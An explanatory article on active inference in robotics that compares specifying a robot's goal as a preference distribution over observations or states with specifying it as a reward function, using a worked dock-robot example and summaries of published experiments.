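# Specifying robot goals as preferred observations instead of rewards

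## How a robot can be given a goal without a reward function

In active inference, an agent perceives and acts by reducing the mismatch between what its model predicts and what it senses. The framework began in computational neuroscience as a theory of how the brain works, based on a principle Karl Friston proposed. Engineers have since tried it on machines. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) surveys its uses in estimating a robot's state, controlling its movements and planning ahead.

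In reinforcement learning, a designer states the task as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, and the agent maximises the expected sum of those numbers. In active inference, the designer instead writes a preference distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes the robot should bring about, or builds into the robot's model a prior that pulls its state towards a target. The robot "expects" to reach its goal only in the sense that its equations assign the goal a high probability. It then acts to make its sensor readings match that expectation.

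### One task, written twice

Consider a wheeled robot with a camera that must reach its charging dock without hitting anything. A contact under the chassis closes when the robot sits on the dock, and a bumper switch closes when it hits something. If neither has closed by the end of a run, the robot is somewhere else in the room. A designer could state the task in either of these ways (all figures for the dock robot are illustrative):

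| Outcome | Sensor signal | Reward | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dock | charging contact closed | +10 | 0.90 |
| Elsewhere | neither switch closed | 0 | 0.09 |
| Collision | bumper switch closed | −50 | 0.01 |

A reward function is part of a standard kind of decision problem. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) defines this problem by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A solution is a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that yields the most reward over time.

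The preference column sums to one because it is a probability distribution, but it does not forecast what the robot will observe. A robot with worn wheels may predict that it will collide often, while its preference for collisions stays at 0.01. Neither column contains a route to the dock. A designer can convert rewards into preferences with a short formula, but the two approaches treat the reward signal differently. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that reward has no special status in active inference, because it is one more thing the agent can observe and the agent may prefer any observation to any other.

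### What the robot's model contains

An observation, $o$, is a sensor reading, such as a camera image, a wheel speed or a contact signal. A hidden state, $s$, is a fact about the world or the robot that the robot must infer from observations. Suppose the shortest way to the dock runs through a passage behind a sofa, and the passage may be clear or blocked. The robot can't observe which is true directly, so it uses the camera image to compute a belief $Q(s)$, which assigns a probability to each possibility.

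To do so it needs a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states change under its actions and produce observations. For a single moment the model has two factors:

$$P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The likelihood gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the prior gives the probability of each state before the robot observes anything. For planning, the designer also specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and the action.

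Variational free energy measures how badly a belief and a model account for an observation:

$$F = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

The first term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the robot's belief with the belief Bayes' rule would give. The last term, $-\ln P(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the model gave that observation a low probability. Computing surprise directly requires summing over every possible hidden state, which soon becomes impractical. The robot can use free energy instead, because it is never less than surprise and can be computed from $Q(s)$ and the generative model alone.

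Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the passage is clear. The camera then shows a gap, an image that has probability 0.8 if the passage is clear and 0.2 if it is blocked. With the old belief, free energy is 0.92. When the robot raises its belief in "clear" to 0.8, the divergence falls to zero and free energy drops to 0.69, which is the surprise of the image. In active inference, this belief update is perception, and it happens before the robot decides where to drive.

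### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy concerns an observation that has already arrived. To choose among plans the robot needs a score for observations that it has yet to make, and expected free energy, $G$, is that score. The robot predicts the outcomes of each plan $\pi$, computes $G$, and favours the plan with the lowest value. If $C(o)$ stands for the preference distribution, one standard form is

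$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln C(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big]\Big]$$

The first term averages the log preference over the plan's predicted outcomes and draws the robot towards the dock and away from obstacles. The second is the information gain, the expected change in the robot's beliefs from the observations the plan would produce. It draws the robot towards places where it would learn something. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies this form to a vehicle that may meet a pedestrian hidden behind an obstruction. The preference term favours moving forward without a collision, and the information term favours peeking round the obstruction.

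The other standard form rearranges the same quantity:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\Big[H\big[P(o \mid s)\big]\Big]$$

The first term, risk, is the divergence between the outcomes predicted under a plan and the preference distribution. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty (entropy, $H$) about what the robot would observe even if it knew the hidden state. Minimising ambiguity steers the robot towards places where its sensors give predictable readings, such as along a well-lit wall rather than across a floor full of glare.

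Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the two forms are equal. By Bayes' rule, information gain equals the total uncertainty about a plan's outcomes minus the ambiguity. Substituting that difference into the first form and grouping the total uncertainty with the preference term gives the divergence in the second. They also note that nobody has yet rigorously justified taking this quantity as the starting definition; the choice rests on the intuitive appeal of the quantity's terms. They use separate notation for the preference and the generative model because many papers write both as $P(o)$, which makes it easy to confuse what the robot predicts with what it should achieve.

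The dock robot shows how the terms affect a decision. It now assigns a probability of 0.8 to the passage being clear. Driving through is certain to end at the dock if the passage is clear, and certain to end in a collision if it is blocked. The robot could instead take a long way round the sofa. Whatever the state of the passage, that route gets the robot to the dock in time with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it elsewhere.

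| | Through the passage | Long way round |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes | dock 0.8, collision 0.2 | dock 0.7, elsewhere 0.3 |
| Preference term | 1.005 | 0.796 |
| Information gain | 0.500 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.505 | 0.185 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.611 |
| Expected free energy | 0.505 | 0.796 |
| Expected reward | −2 | +7 |

The reward function and the preference term alone both select the long way round. Expected free energy selects the passage, despite a one in five chance of a collision, because driving in would reveal whether the passage is blocked, and the score credits that information even if the robot gets it by colliding. Cutting the preference for a collision from 0.01 to 0.001, and giving the difference to "elsewhere", reverses the choice (0.97 against 0.77). Adding a third plan, in which the robot looks into the passage from a safe distance, would also reverse it if the view were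 informative enough and took little time.

Some designs omit information gain. In *JAXbounce* (2026), a Pong-like benchmark for active inference agents, the agent simulates candidate plans and scores them only by the preference term. The preference is a bell curve over a collision signal that peaks at 1, so the agent aims for contact.

Under the dock preference, a plan certain to end at the dock has a risk of 0.105. A plan whose predicted outcomes match the preferred split of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 has no risk, even though those outcomes include collisions, but its ambiguity may make its total score worse. Sajid and colleagues explain that an agent maximising reward spends all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas one matching a distribution visits outcomes in proportion to their preferred probability.

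### A goal inside the controller

Everything so far treats the preference as a yardstick that stands outside the generative model and ranks plans. A designer can also put the goal into the model itself, as an attractor prior: a prior in a continuous controller under which the robot expects its state to move towards a target. Lanillos and colleagues write the model of such a controller as two equations,

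$$\dot{x} = f(x) + w, \qquad y = g(x) + z$$

where $x$ is the robot's estimate of its state, $y$ is the sensor reading, and $w$ and $z$ are noise. The function $g$ predicts what the sensors will read in a given state. The goal sits in $f$, which describes how the state should evolve. For the dock robot a simple choice is $f(x) = k\,(x_{\text{dock}} - x)$, under which the expected speed towards the dock grows with the distance from it.

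With $k$ at 0.2 per second and the dock three metres away, this model predicts a speed of 0.6 metres per second, but the wheel sensors of a stationary robot read zero. Free energy here is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors, plus terms that depend only on the noise levels. The robot can reduce it by lowering its estimate of its speed towards zero or by turning its wheels until the reading matches the prediction. Both happen at once, and the precisions (inverse variances) that the designer assigns to the sensors and to the prior determine which dominates.

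This controller computes a correction from moment to moment without comparing plans. That suits the steady control of wheels and joints, but the simple attractor above would press the robot against a sofa standing between it and the dock. A planner can predict the obstruction if its model includes the sofa. The difference also matters to the designer, because an attractor prior shapes the robot's beliefs about its own motion, while a preference used only to score plans does not.

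### Where the idea came from

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, took the second route, with a prior over motion. They proposed specifying good behaviour by a probability distribution over desired states and asked whether this would be "simpler and more flexible" than specifying it by expected reward. They tested the idea on the standard mountain-car problem, in which a car must park at the top of a hill too steep for its engine. The car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum, so a prior that favoured heading straight for the summit would fail.

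The experimenters first built an artificial environment. They wrote the desired distribution as a narrow bell curve around the parking place, then adjusted the forces on the car until the places where it tended to end up matched that distribution as closely as possible. For sixteen trials, the agent could not act, and it learned how things move in this environment while random pushes moved the car. The experimenters then removed the helpful forces, stopped the learning and let the agent act. The car backed away from its goal, gathered speed and climbed the hill, even under a disturbance like a strong wind, because its actions cancelled the errors between the motion it had learned to expect and the motion it sensed. When the experimenters lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then wavered at the bottom, and finally stopped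 resisting gravity.

The experiment used no reward function, and the agent did not solve an equation for the long-run value of its states. But before the agent was introduced, the experimenters did the hardest part of the design by running a numerical search for forces under which every path leads to the summit. They also gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the parameters. The result shows that a goal can be specified through expectations. It is weak evidence that expectations are simpler to write than rewards, since the search did much of what a reward-based method would have had to do.

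Two years later Friston turned to human movement and asked whether optimal control theory explains it or misleads the people who study it. In the scheme he opposed, which *Embodied skillful performance* reproduces, an inverse model computes the motor commands that will achieve a goal, a forward model and a state estimator track the body, and a cost function specifies which movements are best. Active inference was meant to do without much of this apparatus. According to *Radical predictive processing*, predictions of sensation replace inverse models and copies of motor commands, and they also absorb the cost functions. This approach draws on ideomotor theory and cybernetics, which already held that an agent selects an action by activating its intended effect, as Priorelli, Maggiore and colleagues (2023) note in *Modeling motor control in continuous-time Active Inference*.

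Even without a reward function, someone or something still has to supply the information about what counts as good behaviour, which is now contained in prior beliefs. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) present replacing rewards with prior beliefs as a way to accommodate optimal control within active inference, and show that these beliefs can specify any optimal policy. *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control*, a study from outside the active inference school, describes the approach as attractive because optimal control has many free parameters that affect behaviour in intricate ways. It adds that an active inference agent's behaviour seems to depend in turn on prior assumptions, such as those about noise.

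### What can go wrong, and what remains to be decided

An objective is misspecified when a robot can meet it as written but fail to do what the designer wanted. This can happen to the dock robot whether its goal is written as a reward function or as a preference distribution. If the reward function gives +10 every time the charging contact closes, the robot does best by repeatedly backing off the dock and returning to it. The preference distribution in the table, combined with information gain, sends the robot into a passage where it has a 20 per cent chance of crashing, although the designer wanted it to hit nothing. Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference bypasses the problem of badly specified rewards, but the second example is reason enough to examine that claim before accepting it.

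Whether a goal is easier to write as a preference than as a reward is a separate question from whether it is less likely to be written wrongly. A fair comparison of ease has to count everything the designer supplies, including the generative model and its precisions, and not only the three numbers in the preference column. A short specification can still be wrong. For example, a designer may think 0.01 is a natural probability to give collisions, and see the mistake only after the robot drives into the sofa.

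## Choosing what the preference describes

The dock robot's task was easy to specify because a switch closes when the robot completes it. Most tasks have no such switch. To specify that a robot arm should pick up a cup, the designer must first decide which quantity the preference distribution covers, then which values of that quantity should have high probability.

| The preference covers | Goal for a robot that should hold a cup | What the designer supplies |
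|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | grip force near 2 newtons, fingers 7 cm apart | target values |
| A goal image | a picture of the cup in the gripper | one picture of the finished task |
| A hidden state | the cup's estimated position lies between the fingers | a model that infers the position, and a target |
| A symbolic state | "holding the cup" is true | a list of symbols, and a model that links them to observations |
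| A reward signal | the highest value of a number the environment sends | a reward function, and something that computes it |

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) surveys active inference agents that use neural networks and sorts their preferences into four types: preferences over observations, preferences over the agent's internal states, rewards used as preferences, and learned preferences. Goal images count as observations, and a symbol such as "holding the cup" counts as an internal state. The "learned" type is defined by where a preference comes from, so it overlaps with the others. For example, a robot could learn a preference over images or over states.

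Mazzaglia and colleagues write in their survey that preferences over observations are convenient because the designer needs only snapshots of the environment in the correct state. However, few published agents used them, because observations with many dimensions are hard to match. To specify a preference over internal states, the designer must know the model and its good states in advance, or let the robot infer the preferred states from preferred observations. Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude that defining an artificial agent's preferences remains an unsolved problem in many practical applications.

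### Why matching pixels fails

When a sensor delivers only a few numbers, the designer can specify the preferred readings directly. A target force and a target gap between the fingers, for example, are easy to state and to check on the robot. A robot that grasps a bottle instead of a cup may get the same readings, so it can reach its targets without doing the task. But the distance between a reading and its target is still meaningful. If the target is 2 newtons, a force of 1.8 newtons is closer to the goal than a force of 0.5 newtons.

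The distance between a camera image and a goal image does not reliably measure how far the robot is from its goal. Suppose the images are greyscale, 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and show a ball that covers 40 pixels and differs from the background by 0.8. If the ball is in the wrong place, the camera image differs from the goal image at 80 pixels, 40 where the ball should be and 40 where it is. Each adds 0.8², or 0.64, to the squared error, for a total of about 51. If the ball is in the right place but the whole scene is brighter by 0.12, as can happen when a cloud passes, each of the 4,096 pixels adds only 0.0144, but the total is about 59.

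A pixel-by-pixel preference therefore ranks the failed task above the completed one. A Gaussian preference centred on the goal image, with a variance of 1 at every pixel, gives the image with the misplaced ball about 49 times the probability density of the image with the ball in place.

The error also gives a planner little guidance when the ball is far from its target. A round ball that covers 40 pixels is about seven pixels wide. Once it is farther than that from its target, the two outlines no longer overlap, and the error stays at 51 whether the ball is ten pixels away or fifty. A planner comparing two pushes can't tell which one brings the ball closer unless one of them moves it almost all the way to the target.

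Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, measured this effect on a simulated two-link arm that had to move its tip into a small sphere. They scaled the scores of a pixel-matching agent so that the best pose scored 1.00. A pose very different from the goal still scored 0.98, because the arm covers few pixels and the background never changes. They add that pixel similarity can also be a poor measure of distance in time. For example, a robot in front of a closed door may be one action away from a goal behind it, although the two views look nothing alike.

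### Comparing an image with a state

Contrastive Active Inference still specifies the goal as an image but does not compare pixels. A neural network infers a hidden state from each camera image, and a second network, called a critic, scores how well an image and a state match, $f(o,s)$. Training raises the scores of matching pairs, in which the state was inferred from that image, and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, in which the image comes from another moment or run. To tell the pairs apart, the networks need to encode what distinguishes one situation from another, but they never have to reconstruct the image.

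For planning, the agent imagines future states and scores each one against the goal image $o^*$:

$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(o^*,s)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j,s)}\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[H[q(a \mid s)]\big]$$

The first term falls when the imagined state fits the goal image. The second rises when the state also fits $K$ other images, so the agent favours states that fit the goal image better than the others. The third keeps the agent's actions varied.

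Mazzaglia and colleagues compared this agent with three others of similar design. The first was Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with predicted rewards. The second was a version of Dreamer with a contrastive model, and the third was an active inference agent that matched predicted pixels with a goal image. Both active inference agents trained with a goal image and without access to the reward function, which the experimenters used only to measure how well those agents did.

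| Task | Dreamer | Contrastive Dreamer | Pixel-matching active inference | Contrastive active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a green tile, 6×6 grid | learns fast | learns fast | average reward mostly below 0.4 | comparable to Dreamer |
| Reach a green tile, 8×8 grid | learns fast | learns fast | average reward mostly below 0.4 | reaches the goal twice as consistently as pixel matching |
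| Two-link arm, large and small sphere | succeeds, more slowly | succeeds, more slowly | fails in every run | fastest to stable high reward |
| Two-link arm, changing video background | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

The last task most resembles the cloud in the pixel example. The experimenters varied the camera angle, the colours and the background video, but the goal image kept the original plain blue background. The contrastive agent still reached the sphere, while Dreamer, which has to reconstruct its images, used its capacity to redraw the videos. The contrastive model also had 3.5 times fewer parameters in the part that links images to states and needed 13.8 times fewer arithmetic operations.

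These results support the claim that a single picture can replace a reward function in some image-based tasks if the agent compares features instead of pixels, but learned features can introduce errors. In the 8×8 grid, the contrastive agent gave high values to all four corners because the green tile lies in a corner. This helped it find the tile, but reaching an empty corner is still a failure. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never encountered the desired outcome may settle for the most similar state it knows. They also kept the sphere in one position so that one goal image would stay valid. They ran all of their tests in simulation; *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) has since reported experiments on a physical robot, with goals that involve several objects.

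### When the goal changes from run to run

When a robot's goal is specified as an image of the completed task, the designer needs a new image each time the drawer or target moves, and somebody must first complete the task to take it. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to Contrastive Active Inference in *R-AIF*, calling goal images impractical for robot environments with varied goal states. A single final image also doesn't show what the robot should do partway through the task.

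Their agent produces its own goal, a hidden state, at every time step. It starts from a small number of successful expert runs, about six episodes per task in one simulated set and about forty in another. After each episode, the agent gives every time step a number, positive if the episode succeeded and negative if it failed. The number's magnitude is largest at the end of the episode and shrinks towards the beginning. A network then learns to output states that resemble those with positive numbers and differ from those with negative ones. As the robot moves, the network keeps predicting the next preferred state, and the agent earns a higher score the more its own state resembles that prediction. A decoder can turn each preferred state into a picture, so the designer can inspect what the robot is aiming for.

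Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent on the mountain-car problem and on 15 simulated manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button or lifting a block, with camera images as observations. They compared it with DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and two other active inference agents. Averaged over four trials per task, it succeeded more often than DreamerV3 on nine of the 16 tasks and equally often on the other seven. It was the only agent to succeed at one door-opening task, and it did so every time. On a pushing task it succeeded in 60 per cent of episodes, against 10 per cent for DreamerV3. It succeeded only 10 per cent of the time at picking up and placing an object, and no agent learned to take an assembly apart.

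It would be wrong to read these figures as a victory of preferences over rewards. The quantity that the agent maximises at each step is

$$r_t + \mathrm{sim}(s_t, \hat{s}_t) - IG_t$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the preferred state, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $r_t$ is the environment's reward. (The last term subtracts information gain about the model's parameters, whereas standard expected free energy favours it, so the agent leans towards actions whose effects it can predict.) The experimenters made the reward sparse, so that it changes only when the robot reaches its goal, but they didn't remove it. Success or failure also determines which states the preference network copies, and reinforcement learning algorithms trained the experts. What R-AIF shows is that a learned preference over states can fill in the long stretches where a sparse reward is silent.

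### Goals in the model's hidden states

R-AIF's preferred states are lists of numbers inside a neural network, which no designer could write by hand. If the states have known meanings, the designer can specify the good ones directly. The risk term then compares states instead of observations, as $D_{KL}[Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(s)]$. The goal doesn't need to specify lighting or camera angle, because the robot accounts for them when it infers the state. But the goal then depends on that inference, so a robot that wrongly infers that the cup is in its gripper has met its preference and has no reason to try again.

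Symbols are the most abstract option. "Holding the cup" covers every grip, every cup and every camera view, and a designer can also use it as a condition in a behaviour tree, a structure that switches a robot between subtasks. But the designer then has to specify which sensor readings count as holding the cup, and decide, for instance, whether a robot that pins the cup against a wall is holding it.

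Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, developed a method for planning towards such states, which they call inductive planning. It separates preferred outcomes, which apply along the whole route, from an intended state, where the route should end. The planner works backwards from the intended state:

1. It marks the intended state.
2. It marks every state from which one action can lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it has marked the robot's current state.
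3. It looks up which states it had marked one round earlier. The robot's next state must be among them, so the planner adds a large cost to any action that leads elsewhere.
4. It adds this cost to the expected free energy and chooses an action as usual.

Suppose the dock is in a study that opens onto a hall, and the hall also leads to a kitchen and a cupboard. Starting from the dock, the planner marks the study, then the hall, then the kitchen and the cupboard together. A robot in the kitchen has to enter the hall next. From there it must go to the study, and the cupboard is ruled out as a dead end without the robot comparing complete routes. The calculation takes little compute because it checks only whether a move is possible, meaning that its probability exceeds a threshold. At this stage, a risky passage may therefore count the same as a safe one.

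The method's clearest test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four balls on three towers, which allows 360 arrangements. Friston and colleagues gave two agents the same 100 problems and allowed 12 moves for each. The first agent had preferences only over outcomes. It favoured the target picture and, less strongly, pictures that resembled it. It solved the problems that needed up to four moves and failed the longer ones. The second agent had the target arrangement as its intended state and solved all 100 problems.

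However, the two agents differed in how they searched as well as in how their goals were specified. The successful agent had its goal in state space and a backward search that could reach 64 moves, while the other agent looked only one move ahead. A deeper search over preferred outcomes might also have solved the longer problems, though it would have needed more computation. The result supports inductive planning as a whole but doesn't isolate the benefit of writing goals as states.

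A maze experiment showed how the two kinds of preference can work together. The agent's intended state was a target location, and it preferred observing white squares to black ones. It took a short cut across a black square when its preference for white was weak, but followed a white path of about 20 steps when the preference was strong. The dock robot's designer could likewise make the dock the intended state and a closed bumper switch an observation to avoid on every route.

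Inductive planning requires precise goals and precise knowledge of how actions change states, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge. A puzzle with 360 arrangements meets both conditions. A cluttered kitchen table doesn't, because it has no ready list of arrangements and the robot can't be sure what a push will do.

They also applied the method to a simplified game of Pong, where the intended states were those in which the paddle hits the ball. On a wide board, an agent without intended states managed at most four hits in a row, while an agent with them played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time. They insist that this was not reinforcement learning, since the agent optimised no reward or cost. That seems to conflict with their procedure, which assigns a high cost to states that lead away from the goal. Marking the ball-hitting states as intended also supplies the same information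 as rewarding each hit.

### Goals without an end state

An intended end state can describe the goal of a puzzle or a docking manoeuvre, but not of stirring a pot or patrolling a corridor, because no single state counts as finishing those tasks. In *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) address this by defining a goal as a category, such as "reach" or "cycle", and, where needed, a parameter such as a position. The designer sets this goal for every time step, and a neural network learns to predict it alongside the robot's joint angles and other sensor readings.

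To plan, the network adjusts its hidden variables until the goal it predicts at each step matches the goal the designer set. A penalty keeps these variables close to patterns from training. The motor controller then uses the network's predicted joint angles as targets. "Cycle" can remain the goal on every lap because the robot satisfies it by moving in a certain way rather than by reaching a particular place.

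In simulation, the experimenters trained a mobile agent on 25 routes to positions behind an obstacle and only one lap around it in each direction. The agent reached new positions with an average error of about 3 per cent of the range of goal positions. It also circled the obstacle with a similarly small deviation from the training route.

They then used Torobo, a humanoid robot, with the network controlling 14 joints in its two arms and hips. Torobo had to grasp a red cylinder and either place it at a given position on a platform or swing it up and down. The training set held 200 trajectories, 120 for placing and 80 for swinging. Over ten placements, the cylinder ended up about 10 per cent of the range away from its target, which the experimenters attribute mainly to imprecise tracking at the far edge of the workspace. Swinging deviated by 1.5 per cent from the closest training trajectory.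 Because this is a different measure from distance to a target, it doesn't show that swinging was the easier goal.

The same network can also run in reverse to infer a goal from movement. When a person moved the cylinder as Torobo would have, the network recognised swinging in all five trials and placing in three of five. Its errors point to the main limitation of such categories, which is that only the examples labelled "swing" define what "swing" means for the robot. A designer who wants a new category has to record new trajectories.

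Even a well-labelled goal can leave out something the designer cares about. In one experiment, the training routes included short and long paths to similar positions, and the agent chose the short one only about half the time because nothing in the goal favoured it. Matsumoto and colleagues added a travel-time cost to the free energy, with a weight they set by hand, and the share of short plans rose above 90 per cent. A reinforcement learning designer would have solved the problem in much the same way.

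### Reward as one more observation

Matsumoto's network treats the goal as an extra channel to predict, and an active inference agent can treat a reward signal the same way. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), the designer makes the observations that count as rewards the most preferred ones. The agent learns where rewards occur by learning the probability of each observation in each state, as it would for a camera or a bumper. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) likewise treats rewards as prior probabilities over observations.

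The designer can also skip the extra sensor and convert the rewards directly, by setting the log preference for each outcome equal to its reward plus a constant. For the dock robot, the rewards of +10, 0 and −50 become preferences of 0.99995 for the dock, 0.00005 for elsewhere and about $10^{-26}$ for a collision. The preference term is then 12.0 for the passage and 3.0 for the long way round. Because the log preferences differ from the rewards only by a constant, this difference of nine matches the one between the expected rewards of −2 and +7, and the preference ranks the two routes as the reward function did. The passage's information gain of 0.5 is no longer enough to change the choice, so the robot takes the long way round.

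Sajid and colleagues concede that the distinction between rewards and preferences is in one sense false, since a reward function can serve as a log preference and a log preference can serve as a reward function. The designer who uses a reward this way still has to write the reward function, but the agent uses it differently. The agent still values information, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate bonus for exploration, which *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* presents as a main advantage. The agent can also combine the reward with preferences over other observations, such as a quiet motor or a full battery, in one distribution.

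*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists as an advantage that a preference model inside the generative model "avoids a separate reward-design layer". That may hold for an agent with a goal image or an intended state, but not for one whose preferred observation is the output of a reward function, because a designer must still write that function as part of the environment. Mazzaglia and colleagues argue in their survey that an agent should carry its preferences into any environment, whereas reinforcement learning relies on each environment to provide its own reward. An agent that prefers a high reward reading also relies on the environment to provide the reward.

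Mazzaglia and colleagues complained in their contrastive study that this common practice plays down the potential of active inference to supply its own objectives. It has continued in recent systems such as *AXIOM* (2025), which learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. *AXIOM* represents a scene as a set of objects and predicts their motion. The environment sends a reward with every image, and the model learns to predict that reward together with the objects' interactions. The speed of learning is evidence for the object-based model, but it doesn't show that a designer can avoid specifying rewards, since each game's developer had already decided what scores a point.

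A preference for a high score is easy to specify in a game because the software already provides the score. A robot that should hold a cup has no such score, so its designer would have to build a detector for a held cup and a rule that turns the detector's output into a number. A preference for the highest number would then add nothing to the specification, and the designer could have written the preference directly over the detector's output.

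## Setting the shape and strength of a preference

Once the designer has decided what the preference covers, they have to give every outcome a probability. Few people can judge intuitively whether a collision should have a probability of 0.01 or 0.001. Assigning points is often easier, such as two for docking, minus two for a collision and zero for ending up elsewhere. The designer can then convert these points into a preference distribution.

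### From rewards to probabilities

The earlier conversion set each log preference equal to the reward plus a constant. Multiplying the reward by a number lets the designer also choose how strong the preference is:

$$\ln C(o) = \lambda R(o) + k$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the designer chooses and $k$ is the same for every outcome. Because the probabilities must sum to one, $k$ has to equal $-\ln \sum_{o'} e^{\lambda R(o')}$. Taking exponentials gives

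$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\lambda R(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\lambda R(o')}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C(o) \propto e^{\lambda R(o)}$$

For the dock robot with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 and $\lambda = 1$, the exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 0.135, which sum to 8.524. Dividing by the sum gives preferences of 0.867 for the dock, 0.117 for elsewhere and 0.016 for a collision. The logs of 0.867/0.117 and 0.117/0.016 are both 2, apart from rounding, so the conversion preserves the differences between the rewards.

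The designer can also use the formula backwards to check a preference written by hand. The dock robot's original preferences of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 correspond to rewards of about 2.3, 0 and −2.2. These rewards make a collision roughly as bad as docking is good, but the reward column beside the original preferences made it five times as bad.

$\lambda$ is the preference strength. The table shows how it changes the preferences for the same three rewards, and which route has the lower expected free energy for each value of $\lambda$. As before, the passage leads to the dock with probability 0.8 and to a collision otherwise, and has an information gain of 0.5. The long way round leads to the dock with probability 0.7 and has an information gain of zero.

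| $\lambda$ | Dock | Elsewhere | Collision | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | passage |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | passage |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | passage |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | long way round |

When $\lambda = 0$, the preference is flat and only information counts. The expected rewards are 1.2 for the passage and 1.4 for the long way round, so the robot takes the safer long way when $0.2\lambda$ exceeds the passage's information advantage of 0.5, which requires $\lambda > 2.5$. The earlier remedy of lowering the preference for collisions alone changes the preference's shape, whereas changing $\lambda$ scales every difference in preference by the same factor. Lowering $\lambda$ to make the robot explore more therefore also weakens its avoidance of collisions.

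For a continuous reading, a common choice of reward is the negative squared distance from a target, $R(o) = -(o - o^*)^2$. The formula then yields a bell curve around $o^*$ with variance $1/(2\lambda)$. If a gripper should press with 2 newtons, $\lambda = 2$ gives a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons and $\lambda = 50$ gives 0.1. The bell curve is symmetrical, so it treats 1 newton and 3 newtons as equally bad, even if the cup slips at 1 newton but survives 3. A designer who cares about the difference can start from a lopsided reward function and convert that instead. (Continuous controllers have precisions to set as well, but those weigh prediction errors against one another rather than ranking plans.)

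### What the conversion leaves out

A reward function may penalize actions as well as outcomes, for example by subtracting 0.1 points for every metre driven. The dock preference covers three endings, none of which includes the distance driven, so a robot that reaches the dock after 30 metres scores as well as one that reaches it after three. The designer can restore the penalty by adding an observation that reflects the distance, such as the battery's remaining charge, and extending the preference to that observation.

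*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues, offers a formal alternative for preferences over states. It redefines a state as the combination of the robot's current state, its previous state and the action between them, so that a penalty on an action becomes a penalty on a state. This makes the model larger, since a room with 100 positions and four possible actions would need up to 40,000 combined states.

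The conversion also discards any constant added to all the rewards, so rewards of 2, 0 and −2 give the same preferences as rewards of 7, 5 and 3. This does no harm if every run lasts equally long, because the constant adds the same amount to every plan. But if a run ends when the robot docks, the two reward functions make different behaviour optimal. Under the higher rewards, the robot earns five points for every second it stays away from the dock, so it does best to delay docking as long as possible.

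Converting rewards to probabilities doesn't avoid this problem, because the conversion implicitly sets a constant too. With $\lambda = 1$, the negative log preferences are 0.14 for the dock, 2.14 for elsewhere and 4.14 for a collision. Suppose a planner minimizes the sum of these values, added once a second until the run ends, and both docking and crashing end it. Leaving information gain aside, spending two seconds elsewhere and then docking totals 4.43, while crashing immediately totals 4.14. The planner therefore chooses to crash, although the original rewards were 2 for the first plan and −2 for the crash.

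A designer can prevent this by scoring all plans over the same number of steps and counting a crashed robot as crashed at each remaining step. Over three steps, the penalty for crashing is then 12.43, and the robot drives to the dock.

### Shapes that cause trouble

It may be tempting to rule out collisions altogether by giving them a preference of zero. But the negative log of zero is infinite, so every plan with any chance of a collision gets an infinitely bad score, and a planner can't tell a 1 per cent chance from a 90 per cent one. Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts (2025), in *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference*, warn designers to keep every entry above zero for this reason. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent receives observations but can't see the state directly.)

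An unreliable sensor can also make a preference impossible to satisfy. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, where each observation has probability 0.6 in its own state and 0.4 in the other. Suppose a camera detects a held cup with this reliability, and the designer sets a preference of 0.8 for the reading "held". Even a robot that always holds the cup gets that reading only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred distribution over states gives impossible probabilities of 2 for held and −1 for not held.

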